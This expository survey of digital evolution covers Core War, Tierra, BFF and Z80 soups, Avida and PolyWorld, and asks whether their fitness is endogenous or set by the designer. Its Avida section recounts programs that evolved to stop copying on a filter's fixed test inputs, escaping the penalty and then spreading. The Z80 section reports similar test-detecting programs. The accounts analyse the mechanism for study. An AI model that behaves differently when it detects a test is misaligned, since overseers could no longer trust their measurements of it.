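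Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in selection. This test measures objective fitness in Watson and Pollack's sense. Winners from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of the human-written warriors, and one especially strong warrior beat 80% of them. Strategies can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but they found 77% fewer circles of three when new warriors faced a long history of winners than when they faced only the latest.

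Warriors from separate runs also performed increasingly alike against the human-written ones, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits. The effect is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. Within a run, warriors also changed less with each round. This is partly a result of the method, because each new winner makes up a smaller fraction of the opponents that the next one meets.

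Digital Red Queen is a limited kind of coevolution because the earlier winners never adapt to the newcomer, whereas Hillis's parasites did adapt to the networks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work let many warriors evolve at the same time.

### Whether coevolution makes fitness endogenous

Fitness was arguably endogenous in both Hillis's and Lindgren's systems. Encounters between variants, rather than the designers, determined which tests were hard in Hillis's system and which strategies were best in Lindgren's, and these rankings changed as the population changed.

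In *Genetic Programming and Co-Evolution with Exogenous Fitness in an Artificial Life Environment*, Waters and Sheppard call a score of this kind "endogenous". They evolved two species of program that fought in a commercial computer game, AI Wars. They used the word for the game's own score, and called the bonuses and penalties they added later, for events such as missile hits and stepping on mines, "exogenous". By the definition used here, fitness was designer-specified in both cases, because their software turned either kind of score into chances to reproduce and replaced the least fit programs.

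| Question | Hillis's networks | Lindgren's strategies | Core War warriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | The parasites' lists, under Hillis's rule for counting failures | Matches, under the designer's payoffs | Battles, under the designers' survival formula |
| Who makes the copies? | The program | The program, according to payoff | A language model, from warriors that the program picks |
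| Who removes variants? | The program, which drops the worse half | The program, which shrinks low-paid strategies | The program, when a newcomer outscores the holder of a cell |
| Where do resources come from? | A fixed number of grid places | A fixed number of players | A fixed archive and number of trials |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Only the tests that rivals face | Only the payoffs of others | Only the battles that others face |

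Taylor grants that coevolutionary systems feel less determinate than ordinary genetic algorithms. He still objects that organisms confined to the designer's game, including those in Hillis's work, can't develop an entirely new one. A sorting network can get better at sorting, but it can't evolve some other way to survive.

The best reply is that a rich enough game is hardly a restriction. Core War can express any computation, and its players have invented strategies as different as bombing the memory at intervals and scanning it for enemies. The game can also change. In a system called POET, the environments evolve along with the agents. Nor can fixed rules alone make fitness designer-specified, since the simulations that Taylor contrasts with coevolution also have fixed rules.

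In this respect the reply succeeds, but it does not address the link between winning and copying. Hillis could have changed which networks became parents without changing any comparison they made, by counting their failures differently. *Learning lessons from the common cold* did this to the parasites by rewarding the same victories differently. Kumar and colleagues could likewise replay the same battles, reward memory use instead of survival, and get different parents. With Spiegelman's RNA, an experimenter who wants different molecules to multiply has to change what happens to the molecules, for example by adding an inhibitor.

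Coevolution therefore replaces f(x) with f(x, P), so a candidate x's fitness also depends on its rivals P, but the designer's function f still determines which candidates are copied. Fitness can thus be frequency-dependent without being endogenous. In real animals that fight over food, it can be both, because injuries and meals affect reproduction directly, without a payoff table.

Core War comes close to endogenous fitness but doesn't have it. Some warriors copy their own code elsewhere in memory, which can help them survive a battle. These copies don't count as offspring, because only the source code in the archive carries over, and the program keeps it there according to its survival score. In Tierra, by contrast, the copies in memory are the next generation, and parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code.

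## Tierra and digital soups: programs that copy themselves

All the programs in Tierra descend from one that Thomas Ray wrote by hand. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how parasites and other unplanned strategies evolved from this program. More recent experiments start with random bytes and no self-copying program, which tests whether a designer has to supply the first one.

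### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with one shared memory, which Ray called the soup. The soup usually had room for 60,000 instructions, and each program in it had its own simulated processor. Using a simulated computer kept mutating, self-copying code from becoming a virus on real computers. It also let Ray design a language whose programs could survive mutation, since almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. He suspected that one cause of this fragility was the huge number of possible instructions. Core War has about ten operations, but Ray counted some 100 billion instructions once he included the numbers attached to them, compared with 32 in Tierra.

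Tierra's instructions contain no numerical addresses, so programs find places in the soup by matching patterns. Two of the 32 instructions, written 0 and 1, do nothing when run and serve as marks. A call followed by 0 0 1 1 sends the processor to the nearest place marked with the opposite pattern, 1 1 0 0.

Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, to debug the simulator. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are marks, and it reproduces in four steps:

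1. It finds the marks at its beginning (1 1 1 1) and end (1 1 1 0) and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of free memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, marked 1 1 0 0, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the copy, which receives its own processor, and starts on the next one.

The first copy takes 839 processor steps and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs and their unfinished copies fill the soup.

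A part of the system called the slicer gives each program a short turn on the real processor. Another part, the reaper, deletes programs when memory runs out. Newborn programs join the bottom of the reaper's queue, and the reaper always deletes the program at the top. A program moves up one place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down one place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that often fail. The error counts of its neighbours in the queue can block either move. In general, older and more error-prone programs die first.

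Tierra flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 steps. It also flips a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result, for example by adding 2 instead of 1. Later in a run, some programs copy so inaccurately that they mix code from different programs, and evolution can then continue without flipped bits or faulty instructions.

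### Parasites and what followed them

One flipped bit in the ancestor is enough to produce a parasite. If the third digit of the mark on the copy procedure changes, 1 1 0 0 becomes 1 1 1 0, which also marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its length only as far as this false ending and gets 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copy procedure.

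This 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone in the soup, but it can near an ancestor. When it calls the copy procedure it lacks, Tierra searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and finds the procedure in a neighbour. Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code but not write in each other's memory, so the parasite's processor can run the neighbour's procedure. Since this processor still holds the parasite's address and length, the procedure copies the parasite. It then returns control to the parasite's own code, which splits off the offspring.

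Parasites harm their hosts only by competing for space and processor time, but they are strong competitors. In a short online note, *parasites*, Ray (1996) says that parasites could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they copied only about half as much code.

This advantage depends on how common the parasites are. As hosts become scarce, more parasites fail to find a copy procedure within range. Each failed call counts as an error, so the reaper deletes these parasites sooner. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey can. A parasite's expected number of descendants, w, can thus be zero, or lower or higher than its host's, without any change to its 45 instructions.

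Parasites can also preserve diversity. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, started a soup with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite.

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasite. Ray placed the parasite between two of these programs, and it reproduced for a while before dying out. In the same test with the ancestor, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could coexist with the resistant hosts, but 14 other parasites of that length could not invade them.

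Other programs, which Ray called hyperparasites, exploited parasites. One of these differs from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. When a parasite's processor runs this hyperparasite's copy procedure, it continues into the hyperparasite's reproduction loop instead of returning to the code that called the procedure. The loop replaces the stored address and length with the hyperparasite's own, and from then on the parasite's processor copies the hyperparasite.

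Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a soup of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved, and they could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Each one returned to its own beginning by jumping to a mark at the end of the neighbour before it in memory, and the processor ran on from there into the program. This helped them use shorter marks, so they had less code to copy. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between these cooperating neighbours, captured the processor as it crossed, and used it to copy themselves.

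A designer could not have specified these strategies in a score beforehand, because each depends on other programs that had not yet evolved. The hyperparasite's changes gain it extra processors only when parasites are present, and cheaters need cooperators. An obvious score for self-copying programs would test whether each can copy itself when run alone, but parasites and cooperators would both score zero.

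### Ray's argument and his own design choices

Ray objected to simulators that fix selection in advance. He argued that organisms that copy themselves are free to "invent their own fitness functions", by which he meant that they can evolve new ways of leaving descendants, including ways of exploiting each other that people would never have thought of.

The parasites and their successors are good evidence for this, but self-replication was not the only cause. Taylor (2014) points out in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that a system must also allow new kinds of interaction. Tierra's language allowed parasitism but ruled out many other interactions, and every run eventually produced only neutral variations.

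Ray also designed the ancestor, the instruction set, the protection of memory, the mutation rates, the slicer and the reaper. His slicer settings strongly affected which programs spread. If every program gets the same number of steps per turn, short programs finish their copies sooner. In one run, programs shrank to 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to reproduce. With equal processor time, such a program makes about 5.7 copies for each copy the ancestor makes.

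The slicer can instead give processor time in proportion to length. The 22-instruction program's advantage would then fall to about 1.6, since it still uses fewer steps for each instruction it copies. In long runs with this neutral setting, most programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps, and then programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over within one or two million steps. When Ray made the slicer favour long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, nearly 300 times the ancestor's length.

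The reaper adds to the pressure for fast copying. When the soup first fills up, programs generally reproduce only once before the reaper deletes them, so a slower copier may leave no offspring. The reaper's error count is the closest thing in Tierra to a designer's score, although it affects only how soon a program dies.

Changing the rule for death changes what evolution favours. Ray describes a related system in which a researcher named Skipper gave programs a "suicide" instruction that killed whichever program executed it. The successful programs carried the instruction without running it and got other programs to run it.

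### Soups that start without a replicator

Ray deliberately skipped the origin of self-replication because he wanted to study how life diversified afterwards. Other researchers have looked for that origin in software. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) cites Koza, who noticed that random search could find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their main language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control loops.

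In each interaction, the system picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the combined 128-byte string, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same string, so programs can rewrite themselves and each other. The system never adds or removes a program. A program reproduces by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself.

One replicator that arose this way is a short loop that copies one byte on each pass. Its reading pointer moves right while its writing pointer moves left, so it writes the copy backwards, but the copy is still identical to the original because the replicator is a palindrome.

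A successful replicator can spread quickly by repeated doubling, so the time it needs to take over half the soup grows only with the logarithm of the soup's size. When programs sit on a grid and interact only with close neighbours, replicators spread outwards as a wave, and the takeover time grows with the length of the grid's sides.

New replicators are fragile, however. Half the time, a replicator is the second program in its pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one hand-written replicator in a random soup, replicators took over within 128 epochs (rounds of pairing) in only 22% of runs.

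Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, although none had been planted. The researchers traced every byte in one run to its origin and found that the first replicator had appeared at about epoch 2,355. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 epochs, which suggests that the initial random bytes rarely contained a successful replicator. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, replicators still took over in about half the runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

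The choice of language mattered a great deal. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the start of its partner. Programs that copied their whole string soon developed from this, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also arose in code for the Z80, a real processor. An early kind copied itself through temporary storage, but it was usually replaced by one that used built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, later evolved self-copying and mathematical problem-solving together from random Z80 programs.

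No replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but random soups still produced none. When the researchers planted a replicator in either version, it often took over the soup quickly, so the obstacle was getting the first one to arise.

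### How much the interactions contribute

The 2024 experiments detected replicators only after the replicators had taken over, so it was impossible to separate how they appear from how they spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, developed a direct test for replicators. The test pairs a program with random partners through five successive rounds of copying, repeats this several times and checks how much of the program survives. They then compared the soup with generating random programs and testing each one.

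| Source of programs | Average number tested before finding a replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same mix, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between matching positions in the two joined programs. Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as 25 times as efficient as the soup, but they count interactions for the soup and programs for the last method. Each interaction can change two programs, so counting programs for both gives a ratio of about 53.

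Drawing a new program each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation. When they changed one byte in 200 at each step and used the best mix of values, they needed to test 1.9 million programs, still fewer than in the soup. With all values equally likely, they needed to test 950 million, far more than in the soup.

These results undercut the 2024 conclusion that replicators arise mainly through interaction. The soup beats blind random search, but that advantage disappears once the search favours instruction bytes. The best mix also relies on information about where a copy has to go, which isn't in the soup at the start. The new tests used a BFF variant with a single copy instruction, so their times are not directly comparable with those from 2024, although other variants gave very similar results.

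Interaction is still essential for replicators to spread. Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that built longer pieces of code by copying smaller ones together. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup.

### Whether copying has to come first

| Question | Tierra | BFF soup |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | No one, though the reaper counts errors | No one |
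| Who makes the copies? | The programs, sometimes with a neighbour's code | The programs, once a replicator appears |
| Who removes variants? | The reaper | Programs that overwrite their partners, and mutation |
| Where do resources come from? | Fixed memory, and processor time from the slicer | A fixed number of strings, and limited running time for each pair |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Yes, including how programs copy and how much processor time they get, but not the system's rules | Yes, including how programs copy and what they overwrite, but not the pairing rule |

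Ray supplied Tierra with a ready-made replicator, so Tierra cannot show whether selection needs one. The BFF soup shows that selection can start without one. Its designers provided an instruction for copying single bytes and partners for programs to overwrite, but no program that could copy itself as a whole. SUBLEQ suggests that this works only when a replicator is simple enough for undirected changes to produce it.

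The random search finds replicators faster than the soup does, but finding a replicator does not by itself start selection. The search tests each program in isolation, so a replicator cannot become more common. In the soup, a replicator can overwrite its partner, and any inherited difference that makes it better at overwriting other programs can then spread.

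## Avida: self-copying programs rewarded for solving tasks

Programs in Tierra and the BFF soup gained nothing from useful work, so they mostly evolved new ways of copying. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but they get extra processor time if they perform calculations the researcher chose. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) calls Avida the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

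### What changed from Tierra

Each Avida program normally has its own simulated processor and protected memory. It can't run a neighbour's copying code, so parasites like Tierra's do not arise. Programs compete for processor time and for places on a grid whose opposite edges join.

Programs reproduce much as they do in Tierra, but a newborn normally takes a place near its parent. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes the first version, in which the newborn replaces the oldest program in the immediate neighbourhood. Tierra's reaper uses a single queue for the whole soup, so a faster copier can displace programs anywhere, and the population soon becomes uniform. In Avida, a better program has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, which gives other lineages time to evolve in different directions. Adami and Brown found that the number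 of genotypes (programs with exactly the same code) was inversely proportional to age raised to the power of 1.14 in Avida and at least 1.6 in Tierra, so old genotypes were relatively more common in Avida.

The first task Adami and Brown set was adding two numbers. A program ran for 30 instructions per turn on average, and they awarded 100 extra units of time for a correct sum, up to three times. They also gave 30 for repeating a number unchanged and 7 for each instruction that read or wrote one, so that partial solutions also earned time. The average turn stayed at 30 instructions however many bonuses programs collected, so a bonus only moved time from some programs to others. Once every program could add, adding brought no advantage, but a new copy that had lost the ability got far less time than the rest.

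### How bonuses and copying speed combine

The best-known Avida experiment is the one that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) report in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. In their version, a program's rate of reproduction is proportional to

(genome length × merit) / instructions executed per copy

Merit starts at 1, and each rewarded task multiplies it. Including genome length in the calculation cancels most of the advantage of being short, much as Ray's neutral slicer setting did. The handwritten ancestor is 50 instructions long and executes 189 instructions to produce an offspring. The other programs in this table are invented examples of the same length.

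| Program | Merit | Instructions per copy | Offspring for each one the ancestor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 189 | 1.0 |
| Faster copier, no task | 1 | 126 | 1.5 |
| Solves an easy task, copies slowly | 2 | 252 | 1.5 |
| Solves an easy task, copies very slowly | 2 | 420 | 0.9 |
| Solves the hardest task, copies very slowly | 32 | 420 | 14.4 |

A program can benefit as much from copying itself faster as from solving a task. Solving the easy task helps only if the program still copies itself in fewer than 378 instructions, and a program that solves every task but can't copy itself leaves no offspring. The reward for the hardest task is so large, however, that a program that solves it could take 6,048 instructions per copy and still reproduce as fast as the ancestor.

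### The evolution of EQU

That hardest task is a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". It takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions according to the smallest number of nand operations each requires.

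| Functions | Nand operations needed | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program was rewarded for each function only once in its life, and only if it got all 32 digits right. Because the rewards multiplied, a program that performed all nine functions would get about 34 million times as much processor time as one of equal length that performed none.

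Each population began with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, which could perform none of the functions. The ancestor needed 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing. Each offspring went into a cell chosen at random from its parent's own and the eight neighbouring ones, and replaced whatever was there. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

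EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though those populations produced more genotypes (21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million). They produced more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster. But no single simpler function was essential. When the researchers withheld rewards for one or two simpler functions, EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 possible combinations, and in 124 of 360 populations overall.

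Lenski and colleagues also traced every mutation on the winning lineages. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful mutations cut fitness by more than half. One of them came immediately before EQU and destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. When they reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, it could no longer perform EQU.

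In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A program damaged in this way survives only if the next useful mutation comes before selection removes it. In the closely studied population, only two programs ever had the damaged genotype.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had unfairly favored EQU by rewarding simpler functions on which it could build. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, since complex organs are supposed to develop from simpler ones that were already useful. This seems right as an answer about biology, but in Avida the researchers decided which functions were useful, and performing EQU was usually beneficial only because they rewarded it. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful without that reward,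 mostly because it also broke some other function or slowed copying.

### Programs that stopped copying under test

In separate research, Ofria tried to control selection more directly. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he was studying how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from also evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

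Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

This can happen without the programs having any intention or any representation of a test. Suppose 1,000 mutants each copy 20% faster than ordinary programs, and in one of them the mutated code also happens to halt copying on the test's inputs. The test deletes the other 999, which would have competed with it. In the population, the remaining mutant receives different inputs and copies at its faster rate, so the number of its descendants relative to ordinary programs grows by 20% per generation, or about 38-fold in 20 generations.

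Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because programs now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Since only new mutants were tested, a single pass could benefit a long line of unmutated copies. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the population itself and deleting any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors had.

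Lehman and colleagues report this as a first-hand anecdote, without counts of programs or runs, so we can't infer how often such evasion evolves, but the mechanism is clear. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a variant can reproduce only through its score, so one that does nothing during its test gets a bad score and few copies. Ofria's programs could reproduce without passing any positive test, and his filter could only delete them. In the example above, the filter catches 99.9% of the fast copiers but still fails because the one it misses multiplies. Sims's toppling creatures scored well without doing what he wanted, whereas these programs escaped a penalty by behaving differently when the system measured them.

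### Polynomials in a soup of random programs

Avida programs descend from a handwritten replicator. In July 2026, Cicala and colleagues asked whether self-replication and problem-solving could evolve together without such an ancestor. They filled 32 separate grids, called niches, with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each in Z80 machine code. Each niche had its own polynomial for programs to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs had to build the harder polynomials from loops of repeated addition.

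In each epoch, every program has a 1-in-64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The system then pairs each program with a neighbour 95% of the time and otherwise with a program from anywhere in the population. It tests the first member of each pair alone, on three input numbers between 0 and 15. If all three answers are correct, the pair interacts with a probability of 1, minus a small penalty for running time. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. Interactions work as in the 2024 soups, so one program can overwrite the other.

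A program that solves its task must still copy itself to spread. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose one program solves its polynomial but overwrites its partner in only 20% of interactions, while another solves nothing but overwrites its partner in 90%. Their chances of making a copy are 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the program that solves nothing spreads faster.

Cicala and colleagues contrast this with Avida, arguing that extra processor time in Avida ties problem-solving directly to reproduction. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because extra time does not help an Avida program that cannot copy itself either. The larger novelty of their work is that programs had to evolve replication from random bytes.

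The most basic of their four findings is that replication and problem-solving evolved together. They counted a polynomial as solved once at least 10% of the programs in its niche gave correct answers for all 16 inputs. Over 2,000 runs of a million epochs, most runs solved the 18 linear polynomials. Roughly 50–60% solved a typical quadratic, but only 4–7% solved each of the four cubics.

The tasks also changed how programs copied themselves. The earliest successful replicators repeated a pair of instructions that copies two bytes at a time, filling all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved polynomials fell. They were later replaced by replicators built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The LDIR copying code took only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and these replicators withstood mutations better.

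The same replacement happened in control runs without tasks, but more slowly, even though every chosen pair in those runs interacted. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte, programs evolved a copying loop around that instruction. In runs without tasks, this loop had not taken over after ten million epochs.

The penalty for running time produced programs that halted as soon as they had the answer. A minority also behaved differently in tests and in interactions. One of the processor's registers holds the input number during a test, which is zero in only one case out of 16, but always starts at zero during an interaction. Some programs evolved a jump that depended on this register, so they skipped their copying code in the test and ran it when they had a partner. Copying during the test wasted 32 to 46 steps and produced no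 lasting offspring. Ofria was trying to suppress copying and these researchers were not, but in both cases a detectable difference between the test and normal running was enough for such behaviour to evolve.

The fourth finding is that a moderate rate of program exchange between niches helped them solve harder problems. Without exchange, niches solved only linear polynomials, and with exchange in 50% of pairings they solved fewer of the hard ones than with 5%. At the 5% rate, a program that had solved an easy polynomial could enter another niche and evolve into a solution for a harder one. Larger populations did not have the same effect. Cicala and colleagues gave single polynomials to isolated populations 32 times the size of a niche, and these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials. Rewarding nearly correct answers made no significant difference. As with EQU, hard tasks evolved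 when easier ones were also rewarded.

In another control, the system did the copying, overwriting the second program of an interacting pair with an exact copy of the first. This version solved the quadratics in over 96% of runs on average and each of the cubics in 21–31%. Self-replication is a handicap if the only goal is to solve polynomials, because it takes up space in the program and can go wrong. Self-copying programs reached a given solution through a wider range of other niches, but Cicala and colleagues do not claim that this helped the programs solve more polynomials.

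### Artificial selection, natural selection or both

| Question | Avida | Z80 soup |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the variants? | The system checks their calculations against the researchers' reward list | The system checks their answers against the niche's polynomial |
| Who makes the copies? | The programs, which descend from a handwritten replicator | The programs, once replicators appear |
| Who removes variants? | Newborn programs that take their cells | Programs that overwrite their partners, and mutation |
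| Where do resources come from? | A fixed average amount of processor time, shared out by length and tasks | A fixed number of cells, and chances to interact, which are higher for solvers |
| Can heritable traits change any of these? | Yes, including copying speed and share of processor time, but not the reward list | Yes, including how programs copy and how often they interact, but not the polynomials |

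Avida's own users have described its fitness as both designer-specified and endogenous. Adami and Brown wrote of "breeding" programs and said that the task was "entirely at the control of the experimenter". *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) stresses that researchers choose the rewarded operations but do not set replication rates, which result from how each genotype performs in its environment. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, Adami (1995) put "natural" in quotation marks even for Tierra, because the user specifies the environment. He thought "internal" and "external" selection were more accurate terms. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* (1999) describes Avida populations as adapting to both an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, and an extrinsic one that the researcher provides.

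This last description fits best. Avida is like a farm where the farmer gives more feed to hens that lay well but doesn't choose which birds mate. A well-fed hen that doesn't breed leaves no chicks, so reproduction itself works by natural selection. The farmer still decides which trait to reward with feed, and laying well may bring the hen no other benefit. Ofria's filter was more plainly artificial selection, since it removed individual programs based on a measurement he had chosen.

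The size of the reward largely determines how far the designer's preference prevails. In Avida, 13 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU made copying less efficient, but the 32-fold reward more than offset the loss. In the Z80 soup, solving a polynomial multiplied a program's chance of interacting by at most 3.3, and the early replicators still displaced the programs that solved polynomials.

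## PolyWorld, Geb and later virtual ecologies

In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994), Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, describes a world whose inhabitants resemble animals more than Avida's programs do. They see, move, eat, fight and mate, and they have to find their own food and mates.

### An agent's energy budget

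PolyWorld is a flat plain on which food grows in random places. Each agent's brain is a neural network whose inputs are the agent's health, a random number and a strip of pixels showing the view ahead. Its seven outputs control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the agent's field of view and the brightness of its front. Genes set the agent's size, strength, top speed, maximum lifespan and mutation rate, along with the general layout of its brain. Individual connections start with random strengths, rather than inherited ones, and change through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons whose activity rises and falls together.

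Everything an agent does costs energy, and so does having a brain. In each time step it spends

energy = strength × (cost of behaviours + cost of neurons and connections + fixed cost)

Stronger agents use more energy for the same behaviour but do more damage in a fight. Larger agents also do more damage and can store more energy, but they use more energy to move.

Agents have two energy stores, health and food value. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only health. An agent dies when its health reaches zero and becomes food worth whatever remains in its food-value store, so an attacker can kill a well-fed agent without reducing the food it provides.

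To mate, two agents must overlap, and both must activate their mating neurons above a threshold. The program then recombines and mutates their genomes to make a child. Each parent gives the child a fraction of its remaining energy, and a gene sets that fraction.

Suppose an agent's parents have 100 and 60 units of energy (the numbers are invented) and each give it a quarter, so it starts life with 40 units. If it spends 0.5 units per step, it will starve after 80 steps, whereas agents in Yaeger's simulations typically took about 100 steps to have their first offspring. Suppose it finds food worth 60 units in time. At step 100 it has 50 units left, meets an agent that is also trying to mate, and gives a quarter of its energy, 12.5 units, to their child. A sibling that was 1.5 times as strong and behaved identically would use energy 1.5 times as fast, so it would have only 25 units left by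 then and would give its child half as much. Among aggressive neighbours, however, the stronger sibling might be the only one to live that long.

The program never scores the agent during its life. The agent's fitness depends on where food grows, which agents attack it and whether a willing mate is nearby. Yaeger points out that even the fittest organism in the world won't pass on its genes if it fails to find a mate.

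### A designed score for getting started

The first agents have to find food before they starve, and two of them have to want to mate in the same place at the same time. Their brains are random, so they are rarely good at either. If they all die before reproducing, there are no offspring for selection to act on. Ray avoided this problem in Tierra by writing an ancestor that could already reproduce without a partner.

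Yaeger ran PolyWorld as a kind of genetic algorithm until the population could sustain itself. Whenever deaths took the population below a minimum he had set, the program added an agent by generating one at random, crossing two from a table of the fittest so far or, rarely, bringing back the best agent ever. The fittest agents were those that scored highest on a formula that rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once agents were having enough offspring to maintain the population, the program stopped adding agents and the score no longer affected which ones reproduced.

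In some runs, the first random population sustained itself without the fitness score. Others never became self-sustaining, and Yaeger counted them as failures. In runs that used the score and then became self-sustaining, fitness was designer-specified at first and endogenous later. The designed phase could still affect the later ecology, because Yaeger's formula had favoured some of the agents that founded it.

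### What evolved

Yaeger sorted the simpler populations into "species" by watching their behavior. In a world whose opposite edges joined, "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, which worked because food and partners were common enough. "Edge runners" circled the borders of their world, where they met each other and ate those that had died along the way. "Dervishes" evolved on a plain with deadly edges and avoided them by turning rapidly.

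The "indolent cannibals" hardly moved. They mated with their neighbours, killed them and ate them. They were most common in early versions, in which the energy given to offspring was not deducted from their parents, so each birth added food to the world. After Yaeger corrected this, the behaviour appeared only in occasional outbreaks near corners. Cannibals still evolved when he removed the food that dead agents left behind, which suggested that their main advantage was a ready supply of mates.

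Other agents sped up when they saw something, fled from attackers or fought back, and some slowed down at patches of food. Agents also circled food and followed one another, but only in Yaeger's most recent simulation. He had not yet analysed the brains or genes behind any of these behaviours.

A simulation with just over 300 agents of up to about 200 neurons each took 13 seconds per time step on a Silicon Graphics workstation, so 500 generations took about a week.

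### Comparing evolution with random births and deaths

If brains become more complex in such a world, selection may have favoured complexity, or complexity may have increased by chance, because a population that starts with very simple brains has little room to drift towards simpler ones. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, separated the two explanations by running PolyWorld with natural selection switched off.

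They first ran the simulation normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting conditions in what they called lockstep mode. Whenever the record showed a birth, the program picked two random agents as parents, and whenever it showed a death, the program killed a random agent. The population was therefore the same size at every moment in both runs. Agents in lockstep mode still saw, moved and learned, but nothing they did affected their survival or reproduction. They made ten such pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 time steps, or roughly 400 generations.

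They also removed the fallback score for these experiments. Every activity used more energy as the population approached its upper limit. Near the lower limit, activity used less energy and agents could live longer.

Their measure of a brain's complexity was

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

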